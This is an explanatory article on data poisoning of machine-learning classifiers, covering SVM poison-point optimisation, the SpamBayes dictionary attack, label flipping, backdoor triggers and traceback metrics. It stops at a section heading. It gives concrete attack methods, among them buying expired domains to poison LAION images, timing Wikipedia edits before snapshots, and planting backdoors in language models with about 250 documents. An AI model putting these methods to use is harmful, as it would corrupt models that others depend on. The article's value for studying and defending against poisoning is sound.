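# Data poisoning of machine-learning classifiers, and how poisoned training points are traced

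## How training data sets a decision boundary, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a poisoned spam filter might discard legitimate mail, or a poisoned image classifier might label any picture with a small white square in its corner as the digit zero.

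### Learning a boundary from examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email or an image, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Nobody writes this function by hand. A developer collects a training set of inputs, each with a label that names its class, and chooses a family of candidate functions that differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, zero for a perfect one and larger for worse ones. Training is the search for the candidate with the smallest total penalty, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write as

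$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $F$ is the family of candidates, $x_i$ a training input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The formula leans on an assumption called stationarity: the inputs that the model meets later come from the same distribution as the training set. If that holds, a good fit to the training set is a fair proxy for good predictions in use. An attacker who can write part of the training set breaks the assumption. The search still works as designed, but it now returns the best fit to a mixture of honest and planted data.

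Many training programs lower a model's loss using the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. The total loss is a sum over training examples, so the gradient is too, and each example affects the model through its own term in that sum.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) drew 25 red points from a round cloud centred 1.5 units left of the origin and 25 blue points from a matching cloud 1.5 units to the right, with each colour representing a class. A linear classifier trained on these points will place a nearly vertical line between the clouds. That line is the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes from one class to the other. For images of 784 pixels, the boundary is in 784 dimensions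 and can't be drawn, but it works the same way. Poisoning changes the prediction for an input only by moving the boundary across that input.

The support vector machine (SVM) makes the pull of a single point easy to see. It labels the classes −1 and +1, computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and predicts by the sign of the score. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i))$$

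The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero when $y f(x)$ is at least 1, meaning that the point lies on the correct side of the boundary and not inside the margin. As $y f(x)$ falls below 1, the loss grows linearly and without limit. The margin is the strip where the score lies between −1 and 1. Its width is $2/\lVert w \rVert$, so the first term of the objective favours a wide margin. The developer fixes the constant $C$ in advance to set the weight given to each unit of loss. A small $C$ keeps the margin wide even if some points end up on the wrong side, and raising it makes the boundary shift to accommodate awkward individual points.

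Suppose the score in the two-cloud picture is the horizontal coordinate. A blue point (label +1) at 1.5 then has zero loss, and a blue point at 0.4 has a loss of $0.6C$. If an attacker adds a point with a red label at 4, far on the blue side, its loss is $5C$, much more than a clean point is likely to have. Its term in the gradient with respect to $w$ is $C$ times its coordinates, so the term is larger the further out the point lies. Moving the line to reduce this loss raises the loss on the clean points, and training makes that move if it lowers the total.

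The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ is an example of regularisation, which penalises complicated or extreme solutions. Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation as a defence against malicious training data, because a learner with stronger prior constraints depends less on fitting any particular point. They acknowledged that this also reduces the influence of honest points.

A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with a stack of them. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training usually takes many passes through the whole dataset, each called an epoch. The network's decision boundary can curve and fold. A straight line dividing points on a sheet of paper generally can't misclassify one point without misclassifying its neighbours as well. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning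 in Deep Learning*, point out that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise outliers, including poisoned points, with little damage to their performance on ordinary inputs.

### What counts as poisoning, and its varieties

Poisoning happens during training and moves the decision boundary, so the model may misclassify an input that nobody has altered. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and its boundary is fixed. The attacker instead alters the input at test time, for instance by adding a faint pattern to an image, to move it across the boundary.

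Poisoning attacks have different goals. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's overall error, perhaps until its owner switches it off. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output for one chosen input without affecting the others. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a hidden pattern, called the trigger, while behaving normally on other inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and later inputs, because someone has to put the trigger in those inputs.

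Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared random label flipping with a backdoor attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained a linear SVM on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Giving random wrong labels to 20% of the images lowered its accuracy on clean test images from 84.0% to 79.1%. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of three by three pixels on 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Accuracy on clean images fell only to 83.3%, but the model classified 99.6% of stamped test images of other digits as zeros. An accuracy of 84% is low for MNIST, but the backdoor also worked on a more accurate model, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The forest started at 94.8%, lost less than one percentage point to the flipped labels, and, when backdoored, classified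 all the stamped images as zeros. Routine accuracy tests would have revealed the label flipping in the SVM but missed the backdoor in both models.

In the dirty-label setting, as *Diversity Matters* (2026) defines it for backdoors, the attacker may relabel the examples that carry the trigger. In a clean-label attack, every planted example has a label that looks correct, and the attacker manipulates the input instead. Sometimes the attacker can't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors generally succeed less often than those with altered labels, according to *NT-ML* (2025), but they are much harder to spot. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples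 that had altered inputs and intact labels.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. At a rate of 1%, the attacker controls 500 examples in a training set of 50,000.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to categorize because researchers use the terms loosely. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model in full, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. But the "black-box" attacker in *Diversity Matters* has the entire clean training set and lacks only knowledge of the victim's model and training procedure. Biggio and colleagues also gave their attacker the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic but defended it, arguing that it yields a worst case and that a real attacker could collect a substitute set from the same distribution. Claims about how easy an attack is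 depend heavily on how much the attacker is assumed to know.

### A taxonomy and a spam filter

The vocabulary comes largely from computer security. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training (a causative attack) or only probes the finished system (an exploratory one), whether the attack lets hostile inputs through or makes the system unusable, and whether it targets a particular input or inputs in general. Poisoning attacks are causative. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller version of this scheme and treats the three distinctions as independent, which produces at least eight classes of attack. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for network worms.

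Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives every word $w$ a raw spam score

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the fraction of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and $h(w)$ is the same fraction for the legitimate messages. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a message score between 0 and 1. By default a message above 0.9 is spam, one at or below 0.15 is legitimate, and anything between is "unsure".

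The attacker sends the victim emails full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which raises those words' spam scores. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails that all contain the word raises its score to about 0.91. The scores of common words change less because more of the original messages contain them.

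After 101 such emails, built from a list of 90,000 words taken from Usenet discussion groups, were added to a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues note that the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset, so the attacker had written most of the training text. The result is still striking because the attacker could neither choose labels nor alter email headers. The attack also fits the later definition of a clean-label attack, since the planted spam was correctly labeled as spam.

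A targeted version aims to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the message will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new email and rejects any email that does too much harm. In a small test, it caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack aims to get a future message misclassified and may not noticeably change how the filters classify existing mail.

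### How outsiders get into a training set

An email filter retrains on the messages people send, so an attacker can easily add to its training data. Whether an attacker could also poison large image and text datasets stayed an open question for longer, until *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it.

The first uses expired web domains. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images, are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides what image the old address returns. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either dataset for a year, or roughly 40,000 images in LAION-400M. On the day COYO-700M was released, lapsed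 domains costing under $1,000 in total already covered 0.1% of its images, because they had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the list.

The buyer cannot edit the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether the attack still works, using their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked captions that already named the class they wanted, replaced 1,000 of the matching images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of the chosen target image 60% of the time. They did not poison anything that others would download. They also looked for signs that someone else had, and found none, but 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M hosted at least one changed image, and they could inspect only a few thousand of those by hand.

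The second route is to time malicious edits to Wikipedia's snapshots of its text, which are published on a predictable schedule and used by developers for training. An edit made minutes before the snapshot program reaches a page stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator soon reverts it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that this method could reach up to 0.27% of one language model's training data.

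Defences have since improved unevenly. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the original study added checks that a downloaded file matches the one first indexed, but three large datasets released afterwards lacked them. Meanwhile, the requirements for an attack have shrunk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents planted a backdoor about equally well in language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If that pattern holds more widely, the number of poisoned examples is a better guide to the danger in large models than the poisoning rate.

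### Measuring a search for poison

When a deployed model makes a suspicious error, an investigator may want to find the training examples behind it. This search, called a traceback, can fail by flagging clean examples or missing poisoned ones. Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and a method flags 60 examples.

| | Accused | Not accused |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 45 | 5 |
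| Clean | 15 | 935 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poison, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of the poison that the method flags, 45 of 50, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share of the poison that the method misses, 5 of 50, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the method flags, 15 of 950, or about 1.6%.

When poison is rare, a detection method can have a low false positive rate and still have very poor precision. Suppose 1,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M were planted. A method that flagged all 1,000 and just 1% of the clean images would produce about four million false positives, some 4,000 for every poisoned image.

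## One crafted point against a support vector machine

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes took about a hundred long emails, but in 2012 Biggio and colleagues studied how much harm a single carefully placed training point can do to a support vector machine. In selected runs on small sets of handwritten digits, one point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. To find such points, they worked out how a trained SVM changes when one training example moves slightly, then moved that example step by step in the direction that did the most harm.

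### The attacker's problem

In this indiscriminate attack, the attacker adds one point $x_c$ and fixes its label $y_c$ in advance, which leaves only the position to choose. The model's owner then trains an SVM on the clean data plus this point. To judge a position, the attacker keeps a validation set of $m$ labelled examples from the same source and adds up the hinge loss of the poisoned SVM on them:

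$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the score function that training produces when the poison sits at $x_c$.

The attacker wants to raise the error rate on new inputs, so the attack uses validation examples that are separate from the training data. It uses the hinge loss on these examples in place of the error rate, which changes only when the boundary crosses an example and therefore has no useful slope to follow.

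Choosing the poison point is hard because $f_{x_c}$ is itself the result of an optimisation. In two dimensions, an attacker could train an SVM with the poison at each point of a grid and keep the most damaging one. This is infeasible with 784 pixels, since even two candidate values per pixel give $2^{784}$ images. A gradient would give the direction in which to move the point, but computing it requires the derivative of a trained SVM with respect to one of its own training points.

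### How hard each point pulls

SVM training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ plus $C$ times the total hinge loss, and at the minimum the pulls on $w$ balance. The first term pulls $w$ towards zero. Each point with a positive loss pulls $w$ towards classifying that point better, with strength $C$ however large the loss is, because the hinge loss has a constant slope there. A correctly classified point beyond the margin has no loss and no pull. A point exactly on the edge of the margin is at the corner of the hinge, where the slope is undefined, and its pull can take whatever strength from 0 to $C$ makes the pulls balance.

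Call the strength for point $i$ $\alpha_i$. Setting the slopes in $w$ and $b$ to zero gives

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

The $\alpha_i$ are called dual variables because an SVM program can also find them directly by solving a second, "dual" problem. Let $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$, which is positive for a point beyond the margin and negative for a point that violates it. Every training point falls into one of three groups.

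| Group | Strength $\alpha_i$ | $g_i$ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0 | positive | Correct side, beyond the margin |
| Margin | between 0 and $C$ | 0 | Exactly on the margin's edge |
| Error | $C$ | negative | Inside the margin or on the wrong side |

An error point may still be classified correctly, if it lies on the right side but inside the margin.

The table and the condition $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$ together are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the SVM. KKT conditions describe the optimum of a constrained problem, and because SVM training is convex, any solution that meets them is optimal. The attacker can therefore express retraining as a set of equations and inequalities, and differentiate the equations.

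### Differentiating the trained model

Let $K(x_i, x_j)$ be the dot product of two inputs and let $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. Substituting the formula for $w$ into $g_i$ gives

$$g_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1$$

Suppose the poison is an error point, and one of its coordinates, $u$, changes slightly. Reserve points keep $\alpha = 0$ and error points keep $\alpha = C$, as long as no point changes group. Only $b$ and the strengths of the margin points can respond. Write $s$ for the margin group, so that $Q_{ss}$ is the part of the table $Q$ that covers pairs of margin points, and $Q_{sc}$ is the column that pairs them with the poison. Each margin point must stay on the margin, so $g_s$ remains zero, and the $\alpha_i y_i$ must still sum to zero. Differentiating both requirements gives

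$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + y_s \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = 0$$

In the first equation, the last term is the disturbance from moving the poison, and the other two are the SVM's adjustments that cancel it. These are linear equations in the unknown derivatives. Solving the first for $\partial\alpha_s/\partial u$ and substituting into the second yields, with $v = Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s$ and $\zeta = y_s^\top v$,

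$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\, v^\top \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u}, \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = -\alpha_c\Bigl(Q_{ss}^{-1} - \frac{v v^\top}{\zeta}\Bigr)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u}$$

The effect on a validation example $k$ then follows from the product rule, and the gradient of the attacker's objective adds up these effects over the examples that have a positive loss:

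$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial u} = Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -\sum_{k:\, g_k < 0}\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial u}$$

The 2012 paper omits the leading minus sign from the final gradient. An attacker who used the gradient as printed would move the point in the wrong direction and reduce the damage, as the example below shows.

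Every term in the gradient contains the factor $\alpha_c$. If the poison point moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, it becomes a reserve point, and both $\alpha_c$ and the gradient become zero. Influence functions, which the later section on comparing gradients uses for tracing, are based on a similar derivative.

### A worked example on a line

An example training set has three clean points at −1 with label − and three at +1 with label +, and $C = 1$. The SVM's solution is $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the boundary is at zero and all six points lie on the edge of the margin. An attacker then adds one poisoned point with label − at position $z > 0$.

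For $z$ between 0 and 4, nothing visible happens. The poison is an error point and pulls with its full strength of 1. Let $A_-$ and $A_+$ be the total strengths of the three clean points on the left and the three on the right. The two balance conditions read

$$A_+ = A_- + 1, \qquad w = A_- + A_+ - z$$

The solution $w = 1$ satisfies them with $A_- = z/2$ and $A_+ = z/2 + 1$. As the poison moves outwards, the clean points pull harder and cancel its effect exactly. But with $C = 1$, the three points in the right-hand group can pull with a total strength of at most 3, and they reach this limit at $z = 4$.

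When $z$ exceeds 4, the clean positive points become error points with $A_+ = 3$, so $A_- = 2$ and $w = 5 - z$. The left-hand points are still on the margin, so $b = w - 1$. The boundary, where $wx + b = 0$, is therefore at $x = (z-4)/(5-z)$.

| Poison at $z$ | $w$ | $b$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3 |
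| 5 | 0 | −1 | none |

At $z = 4.5$ the boundary reaches the three clean positive points, and beyond that the classifier gets all three wrong. At $z = 5$ the weight $w$ is zero and the classifier labels every input −, although only one of the seven training points is poisoned.

The formula for $\partial b/\partial u$ should reproduce this. Between 4 and 5 the margin group consists of the three points at −1. Since they are identical, $Q_{ss}$ would be a table of ones with no inverse, so treat them as a single point with their combined strength. Then $Q_{ss} = 1$, $y_s = -1$, $v = -1$ and $\zeta = 1$. The poison has $\alpha_c = 1$ and $Q_{sc} = (-1)(-1)(-1)z = -z$, whose derivative is −1. The result is

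$$\frac{db}{dz} = -\frac{1}{1}\,(-1)(-1) = -1$$

which matches $b = w - 1 = 4 - z$. The other formula gives zero for the change in the left-hand strength, and $A_-$ does stay at 2.

The example also shows which version of the gradient has the correct sign. A validation example at +1 with label + has a loss of $1 - (w + b) = 2z - 8$, which grows by 2 for each unit increase in $z$. Here $\partial g_k/\partial z$ is $0 - 1 - 1 = -2$, so only the version with the minus sign gives the correct slope of +2.

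How far out the poison must lie depends heavily on the amount of clean data. With $n$ stacked points per class instead of three, the same algebra shows that the boundary first moves at $z = 2(n-1)$. For 50 points per class, the poison would have to lie beyond 98, almost a hundred times as far out as any clean point. Poison moves the boundary more easily when the clean data is scattered than in this perfectly balanced arrangement, but the cap $C$ on each point's strength protects a large clean dataset in the same way.

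### The algorithm

The attack puts the gradient in a loop. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a longer treatment by an overlapping group, give the steps in a slightly cleaner form than the original:

1. Train an SVM on the clean training data.
2. Copy any point from the class under attack and flip its label. This is the starting position of the poison.
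3. Retrain with the poison included. An incremental method can update the previous solution instead of starting again.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss, and scale it to length one.
5. Move the poison a small fixed distance $t$ in that direction. If it leaves the permitted region, put it back on the region's edge.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the validation loss rises by less than a chosen threshold.

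The steps must be small because the derivative is valid only while every point stays in its group. Once a point leaves the margin group, the linear equations lose an unknown and the derivative can change abruptly. In the example, $db/dz$ jumps from 0 to −1 as the poison passes 4, which cannot be predicted from the slope at 3.9. Biggio and colleagues had no efficient way to find the longest step that keeps every point in its group, so they used a small constant step and recomputed the solution after each move.

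A small step doesn't help if the slope is zero at the starting point. In the example, a copied positive point would start at $z = 1$, on the flat stretch, and the algorithm would stop at once, although a very damaging position lies 3.5 units further on. The validation loss is not a concave function of the poison's position, so climbing it can end on a plateau or at a minor peak. The simplest remedy is to try several starting points.

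The same method works for SVMs with curved boundaries. These SVMs replace the dot product with a kernel $K$, a function that equals the dot product of the inputs after they are mapped into another space, called the feature space. The poison's position $x_c$ enters the gradient only through the derivative of $K(x_i, x_c)$ with respect to $x_c$, and the remaining quantities come from the current SVM. For common kernels, this derivative has a short formula. It is $x_i$ for the linear kernel, which is the ordinary dot product, and $2\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ for the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x_i, x_c) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_c\rVert^2}$. Earlier attacks on kernel methods found the best position in the feature space, but an attacker can't place a point there directly, and that position might not correspond to any actual input. This attack avoids the problem by moving an actual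 input throughout.

A linear kernel needs a limit on where the poison point can go. The value of an RBF kernel falls to zero with distance, so a distant poison point barely affects the boundary near the data. The value of a linear kernel keeps growing with distance, and the gradient can push the point outwards indefinitely. Biggio and colleagues describe the resulting error surface as unbounded. The loss levels off, as it does at $z = 5$ in the example, because regularisation limits the size of $w$, but nothing brings the point back towards the data. Biggio and colleagues therefore confined the point to a box. For images, the box is the range of possible pixel values, from black to white.

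### What one point did in the experiments

The first test used the two-cloud data from the previous section, with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class and $C = 1$. The attacker gave a blue point a red label and then moved it. To check the method, Biggio and colleagues also trained a separate SVM with the poison at each position on a grid and mapped the resulting hinge loss and classification error. With a linear kernel, the point moved to a corner of the box it was confined to, which ran from −4 to 4 in both directions. With an RBF kernel, it stopped at a peak of the hinge loss, where classification error was also highest on the map. The maps of loss and error looked alike, which supports using one as a stand-in for the other on this data.

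The second test used the MNIST digit pairs 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each linear SVM was trained on 100 images with $C = 1$, and the attacker had 500 validation images. For 7 against 1, the attack started with a 7 labeled as a 1. As the attack progressed, the bottom of the 7 straightened to look more like a 1. The lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a ring of noise appeared around the 4.

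The error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts with a copied digit whose label has been flipped, so the starting figure already included the harm from one mislabelled image. The rise came from carefully placing the point, which therefore caused most of the damage.

In 2014 Biggio and colleagues added that each of these single points was the best of five attempts from different starting images. In a separate experiment they added poison points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random draws of the training data. The error rose steadily with the number of points, but it reached 15–20% only when poison points made up at least 4–6% of the training set. An attacker with one typical point should therefore expect a much smaller effect than these selected points produced.

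The results also varied widely between draws, which the group attributed to the small training and validation sets. A training set of 100 images in 784 dimensions is easy to poison. With so many more dimensions than images, a linear boundary can usually fit even a mislabelled image, but it tilts to do so, which affects how it classifies other images. One image is also 1% of such a dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of one point among 50,000. Error was usually higher on the validation images than on the test images. The group attributed this to sample size too, but the attacker had also tuned the poison against those validation images.

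The ascent can stop at a minor peak, so a better attacker might do more harm than these figures suggest. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to find out how much more harm is possible against logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss. As in the attack on the support vector machine, their attacker fixes the labels and chooses the positions, and they replace the inner training problem with its optimality conditions. They added poison points equal in number to 5% to 20% of the clean ones. A local search from five random starts took under a second on seven of eight datasets.

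The damage differed greatly between datasets. With 5% poisoned points added, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset, by 13 on one of forged banknotes, and by 1.4 on one of breast-cancer samples. The largest drop in any test was 29 points, on the banknotes. Costa and colleagues then gave a global solver an hour per case to try to prove that no better attack existed. Their reformulation produced much tighter limits on the best possible attack, but proving an attack optimal remained difficult. Published attacks of this kind therefore show only the minimum harm that is possible, and the worst case is usually unknown.

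The spam results also show that the loss can be a poor stand-in for error. As the share of poison rose from 5% to 20%, the attacker's objective rose from about 908 to 998, but most of the drop in accuracy had already happened at 5%. The loss can rise without more errors because it also grows when wrong predictions become more confident.

### What the attacker has to know

The calculation requires the training data, because $Q_{ss}$ and the three groups come from it. For an attacker without that data, Biggio and colleagues proposed using the surrogate set mentioned in the previous section. Such a set is easy to collect for some systems. For example, to poison a network intrusion detector, an attacker can record traffic of the same kind that the detector learns from.

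Neither the 2012 paper nor the 2014 chapter tested whether a point tuned on the surrogate set still works on the real one. The chapter did test surrogates for evasion attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files, and 100 surrogate files were enough for an attack nearly as successful as one with full knowledge. But an evasion attack needs only the approximate position of a fixed boundary. The poisoning attack exploits which particular points lie on the margin, and with 100 training examples those points could change a great deal from one sample to the next. The wide variation in the MNIST results is also a reason to doubt that the point would still work. However, an attacker who only wants to cause some damage doesn't need the optimal point.

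The attacker must also control the label. In the MNIST attack, somebody has to accept a modified 7 as a 1. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation because in some systems, such as spam filters, the users decide the labels. The modified digits start to look more like the class on their label, which might help them get past a human checker, but the experiments did not include one.

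### Attacks that only flip labels

Some attackers can change labels but not inputs. Examples are a dishonest annotator and a user whose clicks on "spam" and "not spam" feed a shared filter. Such an attacker must choose which labels to flip, within a budget of $L$.

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022, first published in 2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues set up label flipping much like the one-point attack. The attacker picks the set of flips that maximises the retrained SVM's loss, measured against the original labels. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. With 200 training points and 20 flips, there are more than $10^{27}$ possible sets.

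They tried four shortcuts. One selects labels that a new SVM can fit well but the original SVM fits badly. Another treats each label as a continuous number and follows a gradient. The gradient comes from the same differentiation of the KKT conditions, but the labels vary instead of a point, and this time the printed formula has its minus sign. At intervals, the method converts the numbers back into real flips, allowing one more each time until the budget is used up. A third generates random candidate sets and keeps the one that turns the boundary furthest. The last, called correlated clusters, builds groups of flips greedily, retraining to see which combinations do the most harm. It was often the most damaging, but took far more computing time.

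On an artificial dataset with a curved boundary, flipping 20 well-chosen labels out of 200 raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real datasets, with 20% of the labels flipped, all four methods pushed the error close to 50%, about the same as random guessing between two classes. Flipping random labels, or those nearest to or furthest from the boundary, raised the error to barely 30%. These attackers knew the whole training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a later gradient-based method that also worked on SVMs and other linear models that the attacker couldn't inspect.

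Theorists had recommended kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit how far a single strange input can move the boundary. This helps against an attacker who moves points far away, but not against one who flips labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. Xiao and colleagues found that a non-linear kernel can make label flips more damaging, since a flexible boundary bends more readily around a cluster of false labels.

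Researchers disagree about which labels are the most damaging to flip. The boundary-turning method of Xiao and colleagues favours reserve points, which have $\alpha_i = 0$. The SVM classifies these points confidently, so flipping one turns a point with no influence on the boundary into a large error. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, instead have their attacker choose among the points with the largest $\alpha_i$, arguing that these determine the boundary. The KKT conditions give some reason to doubt this as a general rule, because points at the maximum $\alpha_i = C$ include those that the SVM already misclassifies, and flipping one of these gives it the label that the model predicts anyway.

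Bal and colleagues also measured how label flips affect an ordinary RBF SVM. On a synthetic set of 2,000 points in the plane, they flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary. Accuracy fell from 96.8% with clean labels to 90.0% with 10% flipped, 77.1% with 20% and 71.7% with 25%. The same type of classifier lost much less accuracy on film reviews, each represented by 768 numbers from a fine-tuned language model, falling from 91.1% to about 86% with 40% of the labels flipped. They chose these flips for their influence on the language model rather than on the SVM, so flips chosen to target the SVM might have reduced accuracy further.

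In one special case, the smallest successful set of flips is easy to compute. The 2024 paper *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* replaced SVM training with its KKT conditions and proved that this leaves the best attack unchanged, but the resulting problem is still NP-hard. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, observed that it becomes simple when $C$ is small enough. For an SVM without the offset $b$, the condition is

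$$\max_i \sum_j |K(x_i, x_j)| \le \frac{1}{C}$$

Every $\alpha_i$ then equals $C$ whatever the labels are, so the prediction for an input $t$ is the sign of $\sum_i y_i K(x_i, t)$, a weighted vote of the training labels. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side, one after another, until the vote changes. In the six-point example, the condition holds for $C$ up to 1/6. A small $C$ can reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data. The next section covers the guarantees that such calculations make possible.

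### What random flips do to a linear SVM

An attacker can flip labels at random without knowing the model or the data, and this can still harm an SVM. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that the hinge loss is not robust even to uniform label noise, which means that an SVM trained on such labels can have a higher chance of error than one trained on clean labels.

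In a recent benchmark, Khan and Abusaqer used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images in the same format, with 8,000 training images and ten classes for each. The table shows their linear SVM's accuracy on clean test images.

| Labels flipped at random | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 76.7% |
| 5% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| 20% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

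Flipping the first 5% of labels caused more than half of the accuracy loss on both datasets. The slight recovery on Fashion-MNIST between 10% and 20% is probably due to chance, since the benchmark used a single random seed. Logistic regression started out more accurate than the SVM but lost more accuracy on MNIST at the highest flip rate, about seven percentage points compared with five.

These losses are small next to those from the optimised attacks. On MNIST, 400 random flips among 8,000 labels raised the error by less than three percentage points, whereas Biggio and colleagues raised it by more than ten with one crafted point in a hundred. The comparison is inexact because one task has ten classes and the other two, and because the one-point figure comes from selected runs. But the gap is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' label-flip experiments, in which the same number of flips did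 far more harm when the attacker chose them well.

The benchmark's backdoor needed no optimisation either. At higher poisoning rates and on Fashion-MNIST, its success rate against the linear SVM was still above 99% in every case, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The formula $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ suggests why this is so easy on MNIST. The trigger occupies nine pixels in a corner that is blank in nearly every genuine digit, so the stamped images can build up a large weight on those pixels that has almost no effect on a score unless the trigger is present.

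## How much poisoning a defended classifier can withstand

The SVMs in the previous section trained on whatever data they received. A defender can instead discard suspicious examples before training, or use a training method that comes with a provable limit on the worst-case damage. How much these defenses help depends heavily on the data. Even when the training data is filtered, the best published attacks can raise a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The same amount of poison barely affects a classifier of handwritten digits.

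### A limit for every learning algorithm

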